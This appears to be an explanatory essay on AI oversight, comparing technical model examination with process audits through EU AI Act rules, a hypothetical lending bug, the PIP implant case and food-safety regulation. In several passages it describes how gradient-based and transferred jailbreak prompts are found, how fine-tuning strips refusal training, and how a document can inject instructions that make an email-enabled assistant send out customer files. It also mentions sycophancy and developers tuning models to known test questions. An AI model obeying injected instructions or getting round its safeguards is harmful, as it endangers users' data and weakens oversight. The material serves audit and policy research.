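# Does hands-on technical depth make AI oversight bodies more effective than process checks?

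## What oversight bodies check, and how to tell whether they are effective

AI oversight bodies are outside auditors, regulators, government institutes and evaluators that check whether organisations building or using AI keep their systems accurate, lawful and safe. These organisations include the small number of companies that build general-purpose models, which others put to thousands of uses, as well as lenders that use AI to price loans, employers that use it to sort job applications, and welfare offices that use it to choose which claims to investigate. Some oversight work consists of process checks, which review policies, records, roles and procedures without testing the model. Some is technical examination, which means testing or inspecting the model, its code or its data, or recomputing its results. Technical examination usually takes longer and requires people who are hard to hire.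 Any government setting up an AI regulator faces the question of whether it finds enough additional problems to justify the extra time and hiring. The answer depends on who does the checking, what they may ask to see, and what counts as success.

### Who does the checking, and what they can demand

Regulators have the strongest powers. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, lists their powers. The competition authority can require a business to hand over data and code and compel people to attend interviews. The financial regulator can commission a report from an outside "skilled person". The data protection regulator can run tests on a firm's premises.

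The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has authorities check a provider's documents and data before its source code. For "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, the European Commission's *Article 74*, the official text as amended to July 2026, gives national authorities full access to the provider's documentation and the data sets behind the model. They can get the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge compliance, and have exhausted checks on the data and documents or found them insufficient. For a lender, the authority is normally its existing financial supervisor.

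Scrutiny is lighter before such a system goes on the market. In the Act's 2024 wording, the European Commission's *Article 43* leaves the assessment of most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, to the provider alone. Under *Annex VI*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, checks its own technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that development and later monitoring match that documentation. This is close to a pure process check, since none of the steps requires a new test of the model. *Article 43* also lets the Commission bring in outside assessors later, taking into account how well self-checking has worked and whether enough competent assessors exist. The duties start only on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the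 Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it may evaluate a model directly if documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the source code, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that host the model, up to every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the examiners tried. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* nonetheless treats the more modest power to demand information, also backed by fines, as the foundation of this oversight, because without it the Office cannot tell whether a provider meets its duties.

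Government institutes and private evaluators mostly work by agreement with AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators there had the same access as an ordinary customer. They depended on the companies' goodwill for anything more, and sometimes for their funding. Academics and journalists are in an even weaker position. Some told the British regulators that they risked legal action for collecting data from a company's website or creating fake users.

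### Skill, access, independence and power

Someone who is said to have "audited the model" may have had almost any mix of technical depth, access, independence and legal power. Technical depth is the skill and experience to carry out a technical examination and judge its results. Access is what the examiner is allowed to see and use. Independence is freedom from the firm's money and influence. Legal power is the ability to make the firm produce evidence or fix a fault.

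An oversight body can have technical skill, access or independence without having the other two. A regulator may have the right to demand code but employ nobody who can read it, while a university team may be able to analyze a model but have access only to the public website. A specialist firm may have both skill and generous access but depend on the developer for its next contract. Some legal arrangements address one of these gaps at a time. The British "skilled person" report combines a regulator's power with hired expertise, and the EU's 2026 regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. When a well-staffed, independent regulator with full access outperforms a consultant with none of those advantages, the comparison cannot show which advantage made the difference.

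*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the kinds of access an examiner can have, and its definitions are now in common use. With black-box access, an examiner can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect the weights, trace what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, or train it further to see whether a dormant ability appears. Various forms of grey-box access fall between these, such as seeing the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. Outside-the-box access covers material about how a model was developed and how its owner uses it, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. It is separate from the other kinds, so an examiner can have a model's weights without knowing anything about the training data, or have the data and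 code without the weights.

### From paper to model: one lender

A hypothetical lender shows where process checks and technical examinations overlap. Its model estimates the chance that an applicant will default and sets the interest rate to match. Applicants enter their pay and how often they receive it, and a few lines of code convert this into a yearly income. For people paid fortnightly, the code multiplies by 24 instead of 26, as if they were paid twice a month. Someone who earns €1,200 a fortnight makes €31,200 a year, but the model receives €28,800 and sets the rate half a percentage point too high. In this lender's market, most people paid fortnightly are women in care and cleaning work. The developers trained the model on correct yearly incomes, so the model itself is sound, and the paperwork is complete.

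An examiner who reads the lender's policies learns that every model has a named owner, that a committee reviews fairness each year, and that the bank requires model validation. Model validation is an independent check, usually done inside a bank, that a model is sound and fit for its use. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls reviewing policies in this way a governance audit. Everything in this lender's policies is true, and the audit still misses the error. It would have caught a lender where nobody was responsible for the model.

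Sampling records goes further. The examiner pulls the files for 25 changes to the model, looks for a test report and a signature, and finds both every time. This is good evidence that staff follow the policy. A sharper examiner might also notice in the report on the income code that the testers tried only monthly pay, or find in the complaints file that three borrowers asked why their rate rose when they changed jobs and earned the same. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish structural information (policies, organisation charts), procedural information (internal reports, control designs), operational information (such as incident records and staff interviews) and technical information (such as logs and code). The complaints are operational information. They give grounds for suspicion, but records can establish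 little more in this case, and an examiner needs some technical skill to recognise those grounds.

Next the examiner recomputes the lender's reported finding that men and women with the same risk score pay the same rate. The loan files give the same result, but this is false reassurance because the risk scores themselves are wrong. Women on fortnightly pay have scores that are too high, and the lender consistently charges them according to those scores. A recomputation that starts from payslips would expose the error. Comparing predicted with actual defaults for each pay schedule might also expose it. If the model predicts 60 defaults per thousand borrowers on fortnightly pay and only 50 occur, while its predictions for everyone else are accurate, something is wrong with that group's scores. The lender would need a year or two of repayment data to make this comparison.

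With black-box access the examiner can submit made-up applications, but will find the half-point gap only by thinking to vary the pay schedule. It appears when two applicants both earn €31,200 a year, one paid €2,600 a month and the other €1,200 a fortnight. The more obvious test, changing only the applicant's sex, leaves the rate unchanged because the model does not use sex, so the lender passes. The British regulators class such work as empirical audit and observe that it can show a problem in a system's outputs but does not generally reveal the cause or the remedy. Several versions need little or no help from the firm. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes six inspection methods for regulators of online platforms. Most involve surveying users, scraping pages, posing as users or collecting data from volunteers, and only code audit requires the firm to open its files.

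The last step is to inspect the system itself, and here the kind of access matters more than the amount. Inspecting the weights, which takes white-box access, reveals no fault because the weights are fine. The examiner finds the number 24 by reading the code that prepares the inputs, which is outside-the-box access. Reading it also shows what to change and which past borrowers the lender overcharged. The examiner still has to go back to records and interviews to answer questions about process: why the validation team tested only monthly pay, whether someone copied the same lines into the mortgage model, and whether branch staff were quietly overriding the rates.

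### What counts as effective

Financial auditors have disagreed for decades about how to measure the quality of their work, and AI oversight faces the same problem. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) sets out the competing definitions. The most cited, which DeAngelo proposed in 1981, is the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in a client's accounts and reports it. Discovering a breach depends on skill and access, while reporting it depends on independence. Practitioners tend instead to define quality as compliance with auditing standards.

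For AI oversight it makes sense to add a term for correction, since a reported fault that stays in place still overcharges borrowers:

share of defects removed = P(found) × P(reported, if found) × P(corrected, if reported)

In an invented example, one oversight body finds 90% of defects, reports half of those, and gets half of the reported defects corrected, so it removes 22.5% of all defects. Another finds only 40% but reports 90% of those and gets 90% of the reported defects corrected, so it removes 32.4%.

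An examiner can also make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, which marks a system as defective when it is sound. The other is false assurance, a favourable audit result for a system that has a serious defect. False assurance may be worse than no audit, because customers and managers stop looking for problems. A finding is a defect that an oversight body formally records and expects the firm to fix. Suppose three examiners each review the same 100 credit models, of which 10 have a serious defect, and each records at most one finding per model. The figures are again invented to show the arithmetic.

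| Examiner | Findings | Faulty models found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | False assurances | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every file unread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Reads the records | 22 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Tests the models | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 92 |

By number of findings, the reader of records comes first. By correct verdicts, the examiner who did nothing nearly ties with the one who tested the models, because most models were sound to begin with. (The reader's 20 false alarms may be genuine gaps in the records. They are false only as signs of a faulty model.)

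The example of the idle examiner comes from a real dispute. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) argue in *The State of Audit Quality* that audit quality should mean accuracy, the degree to which audited accounts are free of serious error. The standard objection is that an auditor could issue a clean opinion without doing any work and happen to be right. They reply that this worry is really about accuracy over time, since that auditor would miss an error when one came along. They also note that the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, had reported deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high", yet the share of listed companies that later had to correct a serious misstatement has been low since 2007 against a common benchmark of 5%. They interpret this to mean that the audits were mostly right and the inspectors were measuring something else. That is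 plausible, but companies correct errors only after somebody discovers them, so the lender's mispricing would not appear in such a statistic until someone noticed it.

A count of findings alone proves little. Christensen et al. (2016) found that investors read the number of PCAOB deficiencies as a sign of an audit firm's overall quality, but at least three things can push the number up. The firm may be worse. The examiner may be stricter, as when a new team leader at the lender's supervisor starts writing up every missing signature. Or the rule may be vaguer, since "adequate documentation" leaves room for many more findings than "keep test results for five years". Examiners also go where they expect trouble, which further distorts the count. Rajgopal and colleagues, who worked from 141 enforcement releases and 153 class-action lawsuits, acknowledge that they could not rank the allegations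 by severity and that most of the cases were settled, so no court tested those claims.

Findings are still somewhat informative. Aobdia, who studied PCAOB inspections, defends them because inspectors judge the auditor's work separately from the quality of the client's accounts. Outcome measures blend the two. For example, a lender with excellent engineers will have few errors even if its examiner is poor. In the data of Rajgopal and colleagues, corrections of published accounts predicted all six of the deficiencies that regulators and lawyers alleged most often. This suggests that bad process and wrong results tend to occur together, at least among audits bad enough to end in litigation.

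Deterrence is harder to see than any of this. A lender that expects an examiner to query its model may test the pay schedules beforehand and fix the code, so the error never appears in the examiner's findings. Brundage and colleagues expect a similar effect at frontier developers, which may invest in safeguards earlier if they anticipate outside review. A fall in findings can therefore mean that firms have improved or that examiners have stopped trying. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare firms that face examination with similar firms that do not.

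Any comparison of audit costs has to account for how long the results stay valid. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model itself as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because models and methods of attack keep changing, and they rate governance audits as the cheapest and most durable. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the British regulators raise the same difficulty: some firms retrain their models weekly or even daily, so last month's test results may no longer hold. A useful measure would be the cost per serious defect that is corrected and stays corrected.

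Nearly all these measures depend on the total number of real defects, including those nobody found, which oversight bodies rarely know. Researchers can plant known faults and see which examiners catch them, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic. Two bodies can examine the same systems by different methods, which shows what each missed that the other caught, but not what both missed. Or researchers can wait for failures to surface, but the lender's customers would keep paying the extra half point in the meantime.

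## The case for examining the models themselves

Supporters of technical examination argue that when an AI system misprices a loan or gives out instructions for making a poison, the cause usually lies in its weights, its training data or the code around it, none of which an examiner sees by reading only policies. The firm under examination writes the policies, test reports and model descriptions, so these documents will omit any fault its engineers have overlooked, and the engineers can write them to hide faults they know about. Supporters argue that only people who can test a model will have a reason to distrust one part of the paperwork more than another. On this view, an oversight body without technical depth will approve systems with serious defects, and customers, courts and ministers will rely on its approval.

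### Auditing the controls instead of the work

An older criticism of auditing in general supports this view. By the 1990s Britain had medical audits, teaching audits, environmental audits and many others. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), traced this growth to political demands for accountability. According to LSE's summary of the research, governance had moved from direct control towards regulatory bodies and organisations' own internal controls.

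An inspector cannot sit in every classroom or beside every hospital bed. It takes less work to check whether a hospital has a system for monitoring care and whether that system leaves records, so inspectors do that instead. To pass, the hospital begins to produce what inspectors can examine, such as targets, forms and signatures. The public still expects the audit to catch bad care. Power argues that these expectations "live uneasily with their operational capabilities", because the auditors have examined the controls, not the care. Power later asked, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, why auditing kept growing despite years of criticism. Part of the answer was the audit trail. Recording each step makes work auditable and shapes the habits of the people doing the recording.

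If the hypothetical lender with the fortnightly-pay error expects examiners to sample its test reports and signatures, it could also easily get better at producing them without correcting the error. Power describes a tendency but does not measure how many defects audits of controls miss. The criticism also applies to technical examination. A score on a standard test is as easy to audit as a signature, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

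### Audit-washing

Critics of AI auditing use the term "audit-washing" for audits that let a firm claim credit for good conduct without doing the work. The German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, gives two examples from large technology companies in its report *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessor measures the programme against the company's own goals, which is less demanding than using an outside standard. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. This is good evidence that assessments sometimes give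 false assurance, but weaker evidence that technical depth would prevent it, since a very skilled assessor who had to measure Google against its own goals might have reached the same result.

Facebook's civil rights audit went wrong at a later stage. In 2018 the company commissioned Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the law firm Relman Colfax, to review its record. Their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, criticised the company for leaving up certain posts by President Trump and for its handling of hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them. Murphy and Cacace had found serious faults but could not make the company correct them, and better testing would not have given them that power.

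People use the word "audit" for very different things. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the field "muddled and imprecise", and the German Marshall Fund report notes that a law may use the word for a firm's self-assessment or for a rigorous review by independent experts with access to the data. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that current approaches "can be actively harmful". They believe that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing" and that industry-run audits undermine better ones.

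Their remedy goes well beyond testing models. An earlier version of the paper, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), calls on auditors to cover the whole development process as well as the finished product, consider ethical questions and consult the people affected. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a note for a Harvard law journal, want the government to mandate audits of the data, the model and its deployment. All these critics think shallow audits mislead, but none treats access to the model as sufficient on its own.

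Paperwork can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes systems that keep their approval while their role changes. A provider's update may change a model's behaviour without triggering a new review. Or a company may adopt a model to summarise documents, and its staff may start using it to rank them. The file still accurately records what the reviewers approved. Erpenbach would keep the process controls and add regular checks that the system is still doing the job it was approved for. Testing the model would reveal the effects of the update, but not the new use of the summariser, because that model has not changed. To discover the new use, an examiner would have to watch the staff at work or ask them.

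### What deeper access allows

Casper and colleagues make the most detailed technical argument for going beyond black-box access. A model can receive so many possible inputs that an examiner can try only a tiny share of them, so testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, an examiner who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A skilled examiner does better than chance, but only by guessing where to look. Black-box access also hides how the parts of a system fit together. If a chatbot refuses a request, the examiner cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, so they cannot judge what would happen if the filter failed.

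White-box access lets an examiner use the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would move the output towards a chosen failure. The examiner changes the input accordingly and repeats the calculation until the model fails. This works best with images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words, but researchers have found ways around this. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing.

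Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, came from this method, although the attackers did not have either model's weights. They calculated the attack on an openly available model and then tried it on the closed ones. So white-box methods find failures that people would miss, but outsiders can sometimes benefit from them without having the weights of the model they are testing. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and recommend combining the two approaches.

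An examiner with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short round of extra training. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this may leave the harmful knowledge in place. Several research groups have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove almost all of these safeguards. An examiner who removes them learns what the model could do if someone stole the weights or if the developer let customers fine-tune it.

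A third use is to look for particular information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. An examiner may worry that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, the examiner can only compare the model's answers, but white-box access also allows them to train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no record of the user's politics with which to tailor its answers. This is stronger evidence against sycophancy than any number of matching answers.

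Outside-the-box access often helps in more ordinary ways. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Internal test results show an examiner what the developer has and has not tried. The developer's own code can save weeks of work, because fine-tuning a large model depends on settings that engineers may have spent months adjusting.

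Developers object that auditors might leak valuable models. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in secure rooms on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle secrets under confidentiality contracts. Remote access does not yet fully solve the problem, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some of the results an auditor might request.

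Another objection is that deep access is unnecessary. When lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code, such as checking its outputs. The EU has since made source code access a last resort for high-risk systems but allowed the Commission much deeper access to general-purpose models. Practice has changed less than the law, since most outside evaluators at frontier developers still had the same access as customers at the end of 2025.

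Casper and colleagues survey techniques and show that deeper access makes more tests possible, many of which work in research settings. They do not measure how many more defects auditors find with these tests. Researchers have since begun to test that directly by planting faults in models and giving auditors different levels of access.

### The PIP breast implants

A well-known recent certification failure in Europe involved a product much simpler than an AI model, the silicone breast implant. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold its implants around the world, and some 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). PIP's approved design specified a medical gel from the American supplier Nusil. French criminal investigators found that from October 2002 the company also used an unapproved industrial silicone gel,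 which was much cheaper.

PIP could not sell implants in the EU without approval from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has declared competent for the task. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, set out what the law required of TÜV. It had to inspect PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and check from time to time that PIP was still following the quality system. It could also make unannounced visits and carry out tests. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV assessed the factory eight times, announcing each visit in advance, and approved it every time. It never physically inspected an implant. After receiving information about possible problems, the French health agency sent inspectors to the company for two days in March 2010, and they found the wrong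 gel.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000 over her implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received the implants.

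French courts took longer and reached the opposite conclusion. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the ruling, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that reversal in 2018. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) then held TÜV's German and French companies liable for faulty surveillance of PIP's quality system during a set period. In a parallel case with more than 8,000 other parties, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. It sent the case back over the dates of liability, because the lower court had held TÜV liable from April 2001, before the fraud began.

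The French judges relied on a comparison of PIP's gel purchases with its implant production. In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that required it, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make its gel purchases look normal, which would have made the fraud much harder to spot. But the French investigation found that staff had deleted the purchases of unapproved gel from the database and left the Nusil entries unchanged. A call to Nusil would have exposed the fraud, and so would an unannounced visit, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming.

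TÜV replied that the comparison was complicated because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, match it to one type of implant, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that the reported rupture rate of PIP's implants up to 2007, around 0.04%, was no higher than that of other makers' implants. The Cour de cassation nonetheless endorsed the lower court's view that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly.

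The case fits Power's criticism closely, because TÜV repeatedly approved PIP's quality system while PIP was filling some implants with unapproved gel. Testing implants would probably have caught the fraud, but one test might not have been enough, because other implants contained the approved gel. If half were bad, one randomly chosen implant would pass half the time, but five would all pass only about 3% of the time. TÜV would have had to choose the implants itself, just as an AI examiner needs to know that the model under test is the one customers use.

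The case gives much less support to the claim that only people who can test a product know which documents to doubt. The French courts found their evidence in the paperwork. An accountant with no knowledge of silicone could have compared gel purchases with the number of implants made, and TÜV was entitled to see both figures. It is also a single case, famous because it went so badly. It involved deliberate fraud, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that this kind of certification was never meant to detect fraud and depends largely on firms' willingness to follow the rules.

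The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. The law states general requirements, standards bodies write the technical detail, and the provider puts a CE mark on a system that conforms. Most providers assess themselves, with no equivalent of TÜV, but a notified body takes part for some biometric systems. Under the 2024 wording of Annex VII, it assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, much as TÜV did at PIP. The Act is stricter in that a notified body dissatisfied with the provider's tests must carry out its own. It can also ask for the trained model after exhausting other ways of checking. But these deeper checks begin only once the notified body suspects a problem, and TÜV never suspected one during any of its visits to PIP.

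### Access without judgment

The weakest step in the argument is from access to correct conclusions. Casper and colleagues themselves call deep access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. They warn that auditors may lack computing power and expertise, that companies may shop around for lenient auditors, and that the tools for interpreting large models are immature. In the sycophancy test, an examiner with full access to the weights still has to judge what the result means. If the classifier fails to detect the user's politics, the model may not contain that information, or the classifier may be too crude to find it. Even if the classifier succeeds, the model may not use the information.

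Some of the skill needed is also specific to one model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined models from the AI company Anthropic in 2023. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the audit was clever and well designed, but that Anthropic's engineers could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known METR's approach in detail. Such help improves the test but also gives the developer some influence over it.

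Technically skilled examiners can also test for the wrong things. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper based on interviews with 35 practitioners and a review of more than 400 audit tools, found that the tools are mostly for evaluating models, and few help with the earlier step of discovering what harms to look for. Its author also helped build tests in six languages and found that language models' performance was fragile across them. An examiner who tested thoroughly but only in English could approve a model that fails people who use it in another language.

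An oversight body can also lack technical depth without giving false assurance. A body that reports "we read the records of 25 changes and tested nothing" does not mislead its readers. The danger is that when it condenses its work into a certificate, people will assume it checked more than it did. A surgeon who saw the CE mark on a PIP implant could not tell from it that TÜV had never examined one of the implants. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used, which would help with process checks as much as with technical ones.

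## The case for checking the process

An examiner can test a model thoroughly without learning who decided to release it, what warnings that person had seen, or who will notice if it starts to fail later. Supporters of process checks argue that serious harm often begins with such decisions, and that an oversight body can review them at many more firms than it could examine technically. They add that because nobody can define safe output in advance for a technology with so many uses, a regulator does better to make firms look for their own risks and then check that they have done so.

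### Faults outside the model

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recounts that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never determined whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Testing the software might have exposed this failure, but not Uber's reliance on one person to stay alert and make up for it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing causes.

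Coglianese, a legal scholar, and Crum, a computer scientist, suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. Their suggestion is speculative, but it shows how much the two kinds of oversight overlap, because someone reviewing the plan would have needed to know enough about such software to see which test was missing.

Brundage and colleagues make the argument more generally. They call it an "abstraction error" when an examiner judges all of a company's operations from one part, such as a single model, and so reaches a wrong conclusion. They argue that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and governance interact.

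An evaluator might test a developer's public chatbot for help with cyberattacks and find that it refuses. That finding may be correct and still mislead people about the developer. The developer's engineers may be using a more capable model with fewer safeguards, which the evaluator never saw because it hasn't been released. Or the company may change the chatbot's filters a week later, so customers no longer use the configuration that passed.

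Safe parts can also combine unsafely. An assistant that obeys instructions it finds in documents does little damage if it can only write summaries, and an email program does little damage if a person has to press "send". If the developer connects the two so that the assistant can send email by itself, a stranger can write a document that makes it email them a customer's files. Separate tests of the assistant and the email program would miss this.

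Some dangers have little to do with a model's behaviour. Gomez and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests does nothing to stop someone from stealing its weights. Preventing theft depends on who has access to the servers, what the logs record and whether anyone reads them. They found little evidence that outside assurance at frontier developers covers governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. If it does not, process may be the more neglected side of oversight at these companies.

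These are good reasons to examine more than the model, but they do not show that reading documents is enough. A list of the developer's systems might reveal the unreleased model, but someone would still have to test it, and testers would probably find the fault in the email assistant only by trying the attack. A process auditor can make an abstraction error too, by treating sound policies as evidence of a sound system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have access to model internals and training processes as well as governance records and staff.

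### Making firms find their own risks

The theory behind process checks comes largely from research on food, chemicals and pollution. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three points at which a regulator can intervene. It can prescribe the equipment or method a firm must use, or set a result the firm must achieve. Under the third approach, management-based regulation, it requires the firm to plan, which means identifying hazards, choosing controls, monitoring whether they work and correcting them when they fail. Only some of these rules also require the firm to carry out its plan.

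American meat plants work under a rule of this kind, known as HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). A plant maps each stage of production and marks the points where it can prevent or reduce contamination. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and writes down how staff will check it and what they will do if it isn't met. Government inspectors can review the plan and the records, watch the work and take their own samples.

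Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense when firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed method to suit them all, and when the regulator cannot easily measure the result it cares about. The food industry meets both conditions. Plants make everything from milk to pizza, and fresh meat sometimes has to ship before laboratory results are ready.

Coglianese and Crum believe that process checks suit AI because its uses are so varied. It screens for cancer, drives cars and recommends films, and a single general-purpose model can do thousands of different tasks. They call fixed rules "guardrails" and argue that regulators cannot predict how AI will develop well enough to set them. For example, a ban on using race as an input would not stop a model from learning to discriminate through postcodes, and it might prevent developers from checking for the problem.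 They would instead have regulators put firms on a "leash" by requiring them to document each system's uses, list the ways it could fail, test it and monitor it after release. The required tests could include red-teaming, so this approach also involves technical work, although the firm does most of it.

The argument is weaker for AI with a narrow purpose. Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulator could give AI-assisted brakes the same performance test as any other brakes. A regulator could likewise compare the hypothetical lender's predicted and actual defaults without foreseeing every cause of error.

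Regulators can also combine approaches, as the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* shows for pipelines. The US pipeline regulator prescribes a known method of preventing corrosion, sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure, and requires each operator to write its own programme for preventing damage by diggers and ploughs, because that risk varies by location. The report finds planning rules especially useful for preventing disasters with many interacting causes. On an oil platform, for example, preventing everyday injuries may do little to prevent an explosion. But planning is hard for small firms. When the regulator extended its planning rules to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they had too few engineers and would prefer to be told what to do. Small companies that buy AI hiring tools may well have the same complaint.

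### Why firms may not want to look

The firm usually knows most about its own hazards, but it does not always benefit from finding them. Coglianese and Lazer set this out in a simple model. Let C be the cost of planning and E(M) the profit or loss the firm expects from carrying out whatever the plan recommends. With no regulation, the firm plans only if

E(M) > C

Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning reveals a change that would save the firm $1 million. Then E(M) is $100,000, and planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it reveals a hazard that costs $2 million to fix, and that the regulator will force the firm to fix it. The expected value becomes

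E(M) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm would now rather not look for hazards. If the law requires it to look, it has a reason to leave an expensive hazard out of the plan. A developer that suspects its model has a dangerous ability faces a similar choice when it decides which tests to run.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator often has to penalise firms for poor planning as well as for failing to carry out their plans. It also needs the technical capacity to judge whether a plan fits the firm's data. This is probably the best reply to anyone who sees process checks as a way to avoid hiring experts. An inspector without technical skill can confirm that a list of hazards exists, but may not notice what is missing from it.

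The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant it supervised, but a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, found that they could judge only whether a plant followed its food safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The reviews covered less than 1% of the plants the department inspected, so the rate elsewhere may have been different. But an inspector who was there every day could evidently miss a fundamental fault in a plant's plan.

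Fish processors had even lighter oversight. The Food and Drug Administration visited each one about once a year and usually looked at a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

### Whether planning rules reduce harm

Researchers have better evidence on the effects of planning rules for pollution than for AI. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared manufacturing plants in these states with plants elsewhere, using a sample of just over 31,000. Bennear found that plants in the states with planning rules cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the other plants did, and were more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it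 afterwards.

This design addresses a problem in most research on good management, which is that comparing firms that chose to adopt a safety system with firms that did not may amount to comparing careful managers with careless ones. A state law applies to both kinds of manager. Looking at changes over time also lets a researcher account for some plants having been cleaner to begin with. However, states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways, perhaps because their residents were already pressuring polluters. Plants also reported their own releases, so some of the apparent improvement could come from changes in reporting.

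A second study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, reached a similar result. It followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced toxic releases by 11% to 15%. It counts planning rules as "voluntary" because they require firms to take steps such as filing reports but do not require them to pollute less. Massachusetts had a law of this type, which required firms to write a plan but not to follow it. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. This suggests that some firms had overlooked changes in their own interest.

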